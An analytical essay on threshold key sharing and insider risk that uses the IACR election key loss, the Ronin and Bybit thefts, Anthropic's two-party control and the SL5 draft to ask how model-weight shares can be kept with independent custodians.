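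If all three keys are needed, the count succeeds only if no trustee loses one. The chance of that is 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the election fails 5.9% of the time. If any two of the three are enough, the election fails only if at least two trustees lose their keys. The chance of that is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%, which is about 50 times lower.

Suppose that each trustee is dishonest with probability 5%, the rate IANA assumed for the people who guard the root key. All three are dishonest with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. At least two are dishonest with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%, so the same spare key makes a colluding group 58 times more likely.

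Which scheme is better depends on how much worse it is to expose the secret than to lose it. On these figures, requiring all three keys does less harm on average only if exposure is more than about eight times as bad as loss. If 1% of trustees are dishonest, exposure would have to be about 190 times as bad. The association lost a month, and a leak would have revealed how members voted on their colleagues, so its switch to two keys seems sensible. For model weights, requiring every share could easily be the better choice, because an owner who keeps a master copy can replace a lost share but cannot recall a stolen model.

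heise online's *WTF*, a German news report, observed that the cryptographers had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Readers of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) criticised the association from both directions. One called each trustee a single point of failure. Another asked whether the new threshold defeated the original purpose, since two trustees could now collude. The first reader agreed that it did, and recommended five trustees with a threshold of three.

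That suggestion is better than two of three on both counts, as the table shows. It uses the same 2% and 5% rates.

| Keys needed | Trustees who could block the count | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.725% |
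| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.026% | 0.0006% |

In the schemes that require every key, each added trustee makes collusion harder but failure more likely. Going from three trustees to five cuts the chance of collusion by a factor of 400 but raises the chance of losing the result from 5.9% to 9.6%. An owner who splits a model additively among more hosts faces the same tradeoff.

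Adding custodians and allowing for a lost key can together reduce the risks of both loss and collusion. Four of five is safer than three of three on both counts, and so is five of seven, the threshold IANA chose for the root key's recovery shares. The improvement depends on the extra custodians being as honest and careful as the original three and having no connection with them.

### When trustees fail together

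These figures, like IANA's for the root key, assume that the trustees fail independently. If all three kept their keys on the same server, a single disk failure would destroy every key. Both of the association's schemes would then fail 2% of the time, and the spare key would not help. Likewise, anything that corrupted all three trustees together would defeat both schemes.

Under its bylaws, the association draws the election committee from its board, so the trustees are colleagues with an interest in who joins the board. They at least have different employers. Yung works for Google and Columbia University, and the committee's chair, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, works for a research institute in the United Arab Emirates.

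Software is a more likely common cause. Benaloh and colleagues note that trustees typically all use the same program, often on computers that the election's organisers provide. A dishonest organiser could supply a program that leaks every key while displaying what the trustees expect to see. Even asking the trustees to decrypt something extra might be enough, because few would notice. Ideally, trustees would bring their own devices and software and inspect whatever they decrypt, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no election where this happens and do not expect it to become common soon. They propose giving the trustees' work to secure hardware instead. The devices would sign a record of every decryption, and the organisers would have to publish that record so that outsiders could check for extra decryptions.

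Switzerland's postal service reduces the risk by holding its four keys for government elections on four machines, each with a different operating system, so that one flaw is less likely to expose all the keys. The cantons that run the elections also create their own keys. However, the teams that manage the four machines all seem to work under the postal service's authority, so they are less independent of each other than the machines are.

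### Losing a key on purpose

Several people pointed out in online discussions of the lost key that a trustee who disliked the likely result could claim to have lost their key and force a new vote. A scheme that requires every key gives each custodian a veto. Nothing suggests that Yung used it, and his seat on the board wasn't up for election because it ran until the end of 2026.

Others replied that a trustee can't see the result before handing over their contribution, and would risk public embarrassment for a second vote that might turn out the same. The Helios election page does publicly show which trustee has not contributed. But a trustee who can see the other trustees' contributions can work out the result before handing over their own. In the example above, a trustee who saw the 12 and the 18 could privately work out the missing 3, read the total, and then decide whether to claim that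 the key was lost.

One commenter's proposed remedy was for every trustee to publish a fingerprint of their contribution first, then reveal the contribution itself a few seconds later, once all the fingerprints were in. Anyone who claimed to have lost a key in those few seconds would be hard to believe. A trustee could still refuse at the start, but would have to do so without knowing the result.

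Nobody can prove that they have lost a key, so an organisation can't reliably tell a veto from an accident. It can only choose how many people a veto takes. With n custodians and a threshold of t, it takes t of them to read the secret and n − t + 1 to block it. These numbers always add up to n + 1. If the association required all three of its trustees to read the secret, any one of them could block the count. If it required two, blocking the count would also take two. To require three people for both, it would have needed five trustees.

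A company that hosts an indispensable weight share could also use its veto openly, without pretending to have lost the share. In a dispute over fees, it could stop the model by switching off its servers. With a threshold of two out of three, the owner could carry on with the other two hosts, but those two could also combine their shares and take the model.

### Spare copies and who keeps them

Some commentators thought it unfair to call the failure a human mistake, because the designers of any system that depends on three people should expect one of them to lose something. Benaloh and colleagues had described this weakness, calling the method "even more fragile" than a single key. In the association's defence, its officers are volunteers with other jobs. Ben Adida, who wrote Helios, told The New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part of such a system, "even among the world's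 best cryptographers".

True threshold keys would have avoided the failure, but they are harder to create. Helios needs only about a dozen lines of code to create a key, and a knowledgeable trustee can read them at the ceremony. For a threshold key, the trustees must also send each other secret shares, so they have to meet or take part in several rounds, and even an expert might not be comfortable checking the code on the spot. Benaloh and colleagues found a serious error in a published design for elections. With three trustees and a threshold of three, two dishonest trustees could secretly choose a key they already knew and read every vote without the third.

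Backup copies are simpler. In a university election at UCLouvain in Belgium, the organisers gave trustees laptops without hard disks or network connections, and the trustees saved their keys on several USB sticks. This protects against a lost stick, as long as each trustee keeps their own copies.

Organisers have a strong reason to keep the copies themselves. If a volunteer loses a key, people are likely to blame the organiser or the software supplier, so Benaloh and colleagues warn that both will be tempted to arrange the process so that they hold every key. They could be tempted even with no wish to read the votes. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, trustees' fingerprints unlocked the devices that held their keys, but the election administrator controlled the safes where the devices were stored. The safes also contained thumb drives with copies of the keys, so one office had everything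 it needed to act alone, even though the procedure required several trustees to cooperate.

A model's owner would face the same temptation, because a master copy of the weights lets them replace any lost share and removes most of the leverage a host would have by withholding its share. But anyone who can reach that copy doesn't need the hosts, so the copy needs its own custodians and threshold.

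## Ronin and Bybit: signing thresholds met by one intruder

In Franklin County, one office could reach every trustee's key because it also stored the copies. An outsider can exploit the same kind of concentration. In the Ronin theft of March 2022, hackers broke into one company and obtained five signatures that should have required at least two organisations. In February 2025, hackers tricked three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into approving the same false transfer. The US government blames North Korea for both thefts, which together took about $2.1 billion.

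At both Ronin and Bybit, each signer had a separate key rather than a share of one secret, and a transfer went through once enough of them had signed. The threshold works the same way as with shares.

### A permission nobody withdrew

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and a larger blockchain, Ethereum, through a service called a bridge. Each withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. A higher threshold would presumably have delayed withdrawals.

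In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help. Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game, ran one of the validators and gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. They stopped using the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

| Validators | Who ran them | Who could obtain their signatures in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
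| 4 | Sky Mavis | Sky Mavis |
| 1 | Axie DAO | Axie DAO and Sky Mavis |
| 4 | Other operators | Those operators |

On 23 March 2022 a thief who had compromised one Sky Mavis employee reached the company's four validators, then used the old permission to get the fifth signature. In two withdrawals the thief drained the bridge of 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis had no system for spotting large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

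The FBI put the Ronin loss at $620 million, according to UPI (2022), and the U.S. Treasury gave almost the same figure. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives about $540 million at the time of the theft. The estimates differ mainly because of the price of ether. The lower estimate implies a price of about $2,960 and the higher about $3,420, so the FBI probably used the price on the day Sky Mavis announced the theft.

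The official threshold was five signatures. The effective threshold is the smallest number of separate parties that a thief must corrupt or break into to get that many signatures. Before November 2021 it was two, because Sky Mavis held four signatures and a thief needed one more from any other party. The permission reduced it to one. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, says that Sky Mavis controlled four validators, "which would not be enough to forge withdrawals". For four months, an auditor who listed each validator's operator would have wrongly reached the same conclusion.

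ICANN's 2020 surrogates had metal keys to return, and an officer whose key didn't arrive would have asked for it. At Ronin, nothing would have reminded anyone that the permission still existed, since Axie DAO no longer needed it and Sky Mavis lost nothing by keeping it. An expiry date would have ended the permission without anyone having to remember it.

### What Sky Mavis changed

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight and replaced its own validators. It also increased the number of validators to 11, with goals of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long term. It promised more staff training and devices used only for work, and said the rebuilt bridge would not release such large sums without human approval. The bridge stayed closed for about three months. To repay users, the company raised $150 million from investors and drew on its own funds. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity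 Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* reported that Sky Mavis admitted it may have cut corners on security in its haste to attract users.

A week after the theft, Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause, but who controlled them also mattered. Even with 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a thief would need to break into only one company if that company ran ten validators and had permission to sign for an eleventh. More validators help if unconnected parties run them.

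### Three executives and one web page

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its customers' ether in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline. It regularly moved ether to an account easier to use for withdrawals, and no single person could make such a transfer. On 21 February 2025, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve one. Zhou approved it from home in Singapore. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether was gone.

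Bybit collected its executives' approvals through Safe{Wallet}, a free product from an outside supplier. Hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page where Bybit's executives reviewed the transfer. In a statement that day, reported in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), Zhou said all the signers had seen the correct destination address on a page from Safe's genuine web address. But the instruction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.

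The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts it at $1.46 billion, and Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* quotes an international monitoring group's figure of $1.4 billion.

The security firm Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's, according to DL News. Bybit (2025) said that a second firm, Verichains, had also found no compromise of Bybit's systems. Safe's team agreed about the developer's computer and added that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Reading that code carefully would not have warned a customer, because the hackers changed the page that Safe's servers delivered. Inspecting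 the page afterwards would not have helped either because, according to Fortune (2025), the hackers removed their changes two minutes after the theft.

### Why three people made only one check

Bybit's rule guarded against a dishonest executive, who would have needed two accomplices to make a transfer. All three executives were honest, and each meant to approve an ordinary transfer. Additional approvers protect against deception only if they might notice something the first one missed.

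Suppose an executive checking a false transfer has a one in 20 chance of approving it by mistake. If three executives check it independently, each against different information, the chance that all of them approve it is one in 8,000. But if they all rely on the same convincing page, whatever fools the first will almost certainly fool the others, so the chance stays close to one in 20. The same problem arises in assuming that the root key's custodians would be honest or dishonest independently of each other.

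The executives could not tell from Safe's page that anything was wrong, but the hardware device that held the signing keys could show details of what they were about to sign. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Communications of the ACM that they approved the transfer without checking the full details on the device. Checking them may have been hard in practice, since Safe's team described making transactions verifiable as a challenge for the whole industry.

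One executive could have used software from a different supplier to work out the expected instruction, then compared it with what the device displayed. Verisign does a similar check at the root key's ceremonies, where it compares the file with its own record. Two approvals based on different information would have been a better check than three that all relied on the same page.

Opinions differ on how careless Bybit was. An executive at Ledger, which sells storage systems to companies, told The New York Times that Safe's product was better suited to hobbyists, though Ledger stands to gain from that view. heise's *Biggest theft in history* reported that Bybit's managers had apparently known about the risk. Zhou said he should have paid more attention to it. Bybit maintained in a later press release, *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), that it had followed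 the industry's best practices. Both views may be right, because many large organisations used Safe.

### Protecting the key and checking the instruction

Bybit moved most of its funds out of Safe on the day of the theft. Within a month it had completed nine security audits and adopted more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise each authorization throughout. Bybit also uses more HSMs, as well as multi-party computation, in which several machines sign together without ever assembling the whole key.

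The supervision is the most relevant of these changes, provided the experts don't rely on the same screen as the signers. HSMs and multi-party computation make a key harder to steal, but the thieves didn't need to steal Bybit's keys because the executives used them on the thieves' behalf.

Thieves have since robbed two other exchanges without stealing any keys. In September 2026 Bitget lost $387 million. Its chief executive said the attackers had made false withdrawals look legitimate to a system that processed transactions (Grigera Naón, 2026, *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*). On 29 October Binance lost about $6.3 billion, more than four times as much as Bybit. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026) links the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for the hackers who robbed Bybit. Binance's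 own systems signed every transaction, according to Donnelly (2026) in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*. Exchanges let such systems pay customers without human approval, so the Binance theft is little evidence of how well several approvers would have done. But it shows that keeping keys secret is not enough if the system will sign a thief's instructions.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission found the same weakness when it examined the industry. A notice published by Mondo Visione lists compromised wallets from outside suppliers and insufficient checking of transactions among the main problems. According to Timothy Loh's *Circular to licensed virtual asset trading platform operators*, these weaknesses can arise whether a platform uses HSMs, multi-party computation or multiple signatures. CoinGeek reported that in August 2025 the commission told platforms to allow transfers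 only to approved addresses and to check every transaction for unexpected details. A list of approved addresses might not have stopped the Bybit theft on its own, because the executives had signed a change to the wallet's control. Checking the transaction for unexpected details could have caught it, if the check ran on software that the hackers had not altered.

Both companies shielded their customers from the losses, but at great expense. Bybit's loans from other firms included 40,000 ether, worth about $100 million, from Bitget. Bybit (2026) reported in August that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million. Together, these amounts are about 5% of Bybit's loss.

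### When separate signers help

According to an analysis quoted in *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) after the Bybit theft, multiple signatures "are no longer a security guarantee if signers can be compromised". They never were a guarantee, but they can make theft much less likely. At Ronin, the thief who broke into Sky Mavis would have been one signature short without the old permission.

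The table shows how much independence matters, assuming that each operator has a 10% chance of being broken into over some period, that break-ins are independent, and that an intruder can use every signature the operator can access.

| Arrangement | Effective threshold | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 10% |
| 5 of 9, Sky Mavis can sign for five | 1 | 10% |
| 5 of 9, Sky Mavis can sign for four | 2 | 4.1% |
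| 5 of 9, nine separate operators | 5 | 0.09% |
| 8 of 9, Sky Mavis can sign for five | 4 | 0.04% |
| 8 of 9, Sky Mavis can sign for four | 5 | 0.005% |

With the old permission in place, Ronin's nine validators were no safer than a single key. Withdrawing the permission would have cut the risk by more than half, and having a different operator run each validator would have cut it by a factor of more than 100.

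Two of the arrangements have an effective threshold of five, but the one with nine separate operators is about 20 times riskier. It needs five signatures, so a thief can choose from 126 groups of five. The other needs eight signatures, and Sky Mavis runs four of the nine validators. The thief must therefore break into Sky Mavis and four of the five other operators, which leaves only five possible groups. It helps to count the groups that could reach the threshold as well as the members of the smallest one.

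The higher threshold also makes withdrawals easier to block. If eight signatures are needed, Sky Mavis can block a withdrawal by switching off its four validators, and any two of the other operators can do the same by acting together.

### Counting points of control

Counting key holders by name would have given five at Ronin and three at Bybit, but an owner of model weights can get a more realistic number by counting what a thief could take over.

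1. Number the shares or approvals, and note the threshold.
2. For each one, list every party that could obtain it alone. This includes the custodian, administrators, anyone with delegated authority, and any supplier whose software could copy the share or mislead the person who approves its use.
3. Test the access that each party actually has. Contracts and organisation charts may omit permissions that people have forgotten.
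4. Turn the list around, to show which shares each party can reach.
5. Find the smallest group of parties that can reach the threshold between them. Its size is the effective threshold.

In the fifth step, a share that two parties can reach counts only once. At Ronin, Sky Mavis could reach validators 1 to 5 and Axie DAO could reach validator 5, so together they could reach five validators, not six.

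If no party can reach more than m shares, the effective threshold is at least t divided by m, rounded up. With t = 5, this lower bound was two when Sky Mavis could reach four validators and one when it could reach five. An owner who wants to tolerate some overlap between hosts therefore needs a higher threshold.

Suppose any two of three hosts can reconstruct a model. Hosts A and B have no employees in common, but both let the same outside firm install updates on their servers. Anyone who broke into that firm could copy both shares. The count should therefore include shared software, even if the supplier's employees never visit either host and have no accounts there.

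Taken literally, this method would give an effective threshold of one for almost any system. In June 2022, all of Ronin's validators had to install the same software update, so anyone able to tamper with it might have compromised them all. Hosts that compute together on weight shares would also need compatible software and would probably get it from the same developer. It makes sense to count twice, first including only the people and companies with direct access, then adding software suppliers. If the second number is one, the owner knows which supplier to examine most closely.

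Hosts can depend less on a supplier without each writing their own software. Outside reviewers could give each host a fingerprint of every update they approve, and the host's own staff could check the supplier's copy against it. A thief who altered that copy would then also have to deceive the reviewers or the staff at enough hosts. Hosts could also install updates on different days, so that a problem at one might come to light before the others were exposed.

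The owner should repeat the count whenever a host changes its staff, suppliers or permissions, and also at regular intervals. Sky Mavis discovered its theft when a customer tried to withdraw money that was gone. But a thief who copies weight shares leaves the originals in place, so the hosts could keep serving the model without noticing the theft.

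## Two-party access to model weights inside AI companies

An AI company may never notice that someone has copied its model weights, so it has to control who can read them. In July 2023, Anthropic recommended in *Frontier Model Security* that no employee have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would have to ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic called this two-party control and compared it to the two keys of a secure vault. It wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models, and argued that even AI companies without large budgets could follow it.

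### One request from start to finish

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the two-party rule for its own model weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some further details come from October 2024 plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. Suppose an engineer, Ana, has to find out why a model will not load.

1. Ana starts the day with no access to the weights. Her ordinary tools let her work on models without reading them.
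2. She requests access, proves her identity with a physical security key and writes down her reason.
3. Ben, a colleague, approves or refuses. He has to decide at the time of the request, so he cannot approve a year's worth in advance.
4. If he approves, Ana receives only the permissions that she needs for the task.
5. Her access expires automatically, so it cannot linger like the forgotten permission at Ronin.
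6. Logs record what happened, and automated alerts draw the security team's attention to anything unusual.

The time limit leaves a thief with fewer useful accounts to steal. Suppose 100 engineers each need to read the weights for four hours a month. If they all had permanent access, a thief could use any of their accounts to copy the weights immediately. With temporary access, each account can read the weights only about 0.6% of the time. At other times, the thief would also need Ana's physical key and a reason that convinces Ben.

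Two-party control is weaker than the military's two-person rule in that the second person doesn't have to stay. In a U.S. Navy code room, both people remain until the key is locked away, but Ben can approve Ana's request and go back to his own work, leaving her alone with the weights until her access expires. He also relies largely on her account of why she needs access, so a plausible lie could fool him, much as a false web page fooled three executives at Bybit.

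An employee who can't read the weights might still write a program that copies them from the machines using them. Anthropic therefore requires a cryptographic signature on every change to sensitive code and extra reviews for some of those changes. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that contain the weights. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it out takes almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An additive share is about as large as the full weights, so the same limit would protect it. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary, and its remaining tasks included reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

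### The insiders whom Anthropic excluded

These measures were among more than 100 that Anthropic adopted to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. The standard aimed to protect the weights against most attackers and specified which ones it covered.

| Possible thief | Covered by the 2025 standard? |
|---|---|
| Criminal group, terrorist organisation or corporate espionage team | Yes |
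| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Yes, as a "basic" insider |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | No, as a "sophisticated" insider |
| Employee working for a foreign state, willingly or under pressure | No |
| State programme that specifically targets Anthropic | No |
| Staff of a cloud company that hosts the weights | Disputed |

"Sophisticated" referred to a person's access, not their skill. Ana was a sophisticated insider simply because she could make a request. Anthropic therefore applied two-party control to the people best placed to steal the weights, but did not promise that its defences would stop them.

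Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025 by amending a footnote. According to Anthropic, the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change minor and activated the standard later that month.

The narrower promise was defensible. Anthropic introduced the standard mainly because a model might help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, and few such people have an accomplice with access to the weights. But criminals often break into a company through an employee's account, so a defence that fails against Ana may also fail against someone impersonating her. Two-party control probably helps most against impersonation, which the physical key and Ben's approval make harder.

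### Do a host's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argued that the company had promised more security than it could deliver there. The standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic saw no exception for teams at the cloud companies. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights and arrange its access to the machines. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could probably read the weights from a running machine. The critic estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year.

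Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Another employee initially said the scenario was outside the standard's scope, because security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. The critic thought the word plainly meant people who worked for Anthropic.

Much of the disagreement came from the footnote's definition, which depended on access to "systems that process model weights". A technician who replaces parts in a host's servers has access to those systems but no permission to read the weights. If host staff can be insiders, a literal reading of the footnote excludes that technician from the standard. The critic estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

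The employee later explained that they had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorized to access the weights themselves, and could not say why the footnote was worded differently. On this reading, the standard did cover the technician. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but did not know all the details.

The text supports the critic's reading of "insider", since it lists "internal employees" as a group and deals with hosts under a separate heading. But by the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that the standard covered host staff who had physical access without authorization. The remaining question was whether the protections would work against those staff.

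One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that its own staff could not read customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the critic some support in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states. They note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections must withstand.

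Nitro is good evidence that a lone technician would struggle to steal the weights. It is weaker evidence that the cloud company itself would struggle, because the company controls the buildings and the hardware. Splitting the weights among hosts guards against theft by the cloud company, but not by a technician with access at two hosts.

Anthropic required the companies that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own. These controls included protections against insiders, access records, code review by more than one person, and approval before anyone deploys a model. They did not include a ban on sharing staff with another host.

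### Anthropic's plans in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends stronger protections across the industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. At that point, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO".

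This would bring in the people whom the 2025 standard left out, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendation regardless of what its competitors do. The company also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If the cloud companies joined such a regime, a developer could stop planning for the theft that the critic described. An owner who split weights to avoid trusting any one host would have to decide whether the regime gave enough reason to trust the hosts.

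Anthropic (2026) gives more specific goals in a roadmap it updated on 19 October. The company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. These searches could partly make up for Ben's absence while Ana has access to the weights. But the company would also have to guard against anyone who could alter the records or the monitoring software, because they could hide a theft.

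In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

Two-party control of the weights does not control every use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from the company's own risk report. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access remained possible for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.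 A list of Anthropic's own employees would not have included these contractors.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND, a US research organisation, set out a widely used scale in its 2024 report on securing model weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, describes it as a set of security thresholds for AI systems and lists personnel security among the main needs at the top level. The five levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

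- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state agencies.
- Level 5 should stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies at about level 3 on RAND's scale, which is different from the scale used for Anthropic's ASL-3. RAND includes insiders among the threats at level 3, while Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded insiders with the most access. An owner comparing hosts would therefore need to ask which insiders each host's defences are meant to stop, as well as which level the host has reached.

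The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues tries to turn level 5 into requirements. It was written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and is dated March 2026. The contributors acknowledged in it include the heads of security at OpenAI and the data centre company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, though this does not mean that they endorse it. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

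### How the SL5 draft treats staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job in an AI company to one of five sensitivity levels. People accept more obligations as their level rises.

| Sensitivity level | Obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| 3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also acknowledge the two-person approval rule and give notice of travel |
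| 5 | Also follow special rules for weight custodians and accept limits on later jobs |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the candidate and the candidate's references. It screens people again every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. If someone runs into serious debt between screenings, the next one is on average nine months away at level 1 and six and a half months away at level 5, so the company also monitors staff continuously and screens them early if it finds a warning sign.

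Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one must be a level 5 custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this with split knowledge or an approval system like Anthropic's. The rule for physical access is stricter. Two authorized people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and anyone who isn't level 5 staff, including a supplier's technician, needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit.

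The weights stay in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Enclaves run only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside one. An engineer would have to submit a program in advance, so others could read it before it had access to the weights. A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the results that people legitimately need to take out.

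Such restrictions can reduce the number of people whom the company has to trust, but the remaining custodians still need vetting. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that a private company can do this well enough against a foreign intelligence service, because it can lawfully consult only some of the records open to a government. They leave several questions open:

- Would companies need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet people adequately?
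- How should a company screen foreign citizens and staff at offices abroad to an equivalent standard?
- Can it monitor staff closely enough in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois?

The question about California matters because several leading AI companies are based there. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that the US government's AI Security Center could give companies intelligence about insider threats. It also advises companies to hire security officers who understand government clearances. Government help would improve vetting, but hosts could share a weakness if they all relied on the same agency to decide whom to trust.

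### Separate suppliers but not separate staffs

The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every network link between buildings, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device does not expose the traffic. But neither the draft nor Anthropic's list of controls for hosts requires each site to have separate staff, so the same level 5 custodian could work at two enclaves.

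The omission makes sense for the arrangement Thiergart and colleagues had in mind, in which one company controls every enclave and each enclave can contain a complete model. Separate staffs would then just give a thief more people to target, as at ICANN's two sites. They would help if each enclave had a different share of the weights.

But the draft would make it hard to run a model that way. It forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. Servers that compute on shares exchange data constantly, so physical media would be too slow. The task force would need to relax the rule for shares, or the owner could use the enclaves only to store the shares.

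The draft's limits on second jobs and later employment come closest to keeping two hosts' staffs apart. If hosts A and B both adopted them, Ana might have to turn down a job at B while she worked at A, and perhaps for some time afterwards. The limits would work less well for a maintenance firm that serves both hosts, because its technicians have only one employer. Unless someone checks, the limits also depend on Ana telling the truth.

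NIST's existing control on developer screening, which the SL5 draft includes, would give an owner some of the information needed for such a check. Under this control, an outside developer would give its customer a list of everyone authorized to work on the system, so the customer can confirm that each person has passed the required screening. An owner who obtained similar lists from two hosts could also look for names that appear on both.

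## Can hosts of weight shares be shown to have no staff in common?

An owner with staff lists from two hosts could check them for shared names in minutes. Making sure that each list includes everyone who could read or copy a share would take much longer. The number of people with that access depends mainly on whether the hosts keep their shares locked away or compute on them all day.

### Unlocking a model or computing on shares

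An owner can encrypt a whole model, split the decryption key and give the shares to custodians at different organisations. Each time a server starts up and has to load the model, enough of the custodians meet to release the key. A ceremony suits this design because the custodians are few and meet only on these occasions. Once the model is loaded, though, the complete weights are in the server's memory, where the company that runs the server can read them. The design protects backups and models that are not in use, but it offers little protection against that company.

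To keep the weights from the company as well, the owner can split the weights themselves. Each host computes on its own share and exchanges intermediate results with the others, so no host ever has the complete model. A ceremony can then cover only the set-up, when witnesses watch the owner split the weights, deliver the shares and destroy any working copies. The ceremony is still worth holding. Dauterman and colleagues surveyed firms that split cryptocurrency keys among several HSMs and found that customers could not check whether a firm had set up its system as it claimed.

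After the set-up, people at every host need access to the running machines at all hours, with no outside witness. Encrypting the stored shares would not stop an administrator from copying a share from a running server. Hosts that compute on shares therefore have to keep all their privileged staff separate from those of the other hosts, not just a few custodians.

### Who belongs on the list

Job titles are a poor guide to who is privileged. For the root key, IANA counts every employee, contractor or consultant whose access could "materially affect" the key's protection. For a weight share, the equivalent is anyone who could get a readable copy, either alone or with as many colleagues as the host's rules require. The list would include:

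- administrators of the servers and of the software that divides one machine among several customers
- engineers who can change the code on those servers or approve changes to it
- people who issue passwords and permissions, since they could give themselves access
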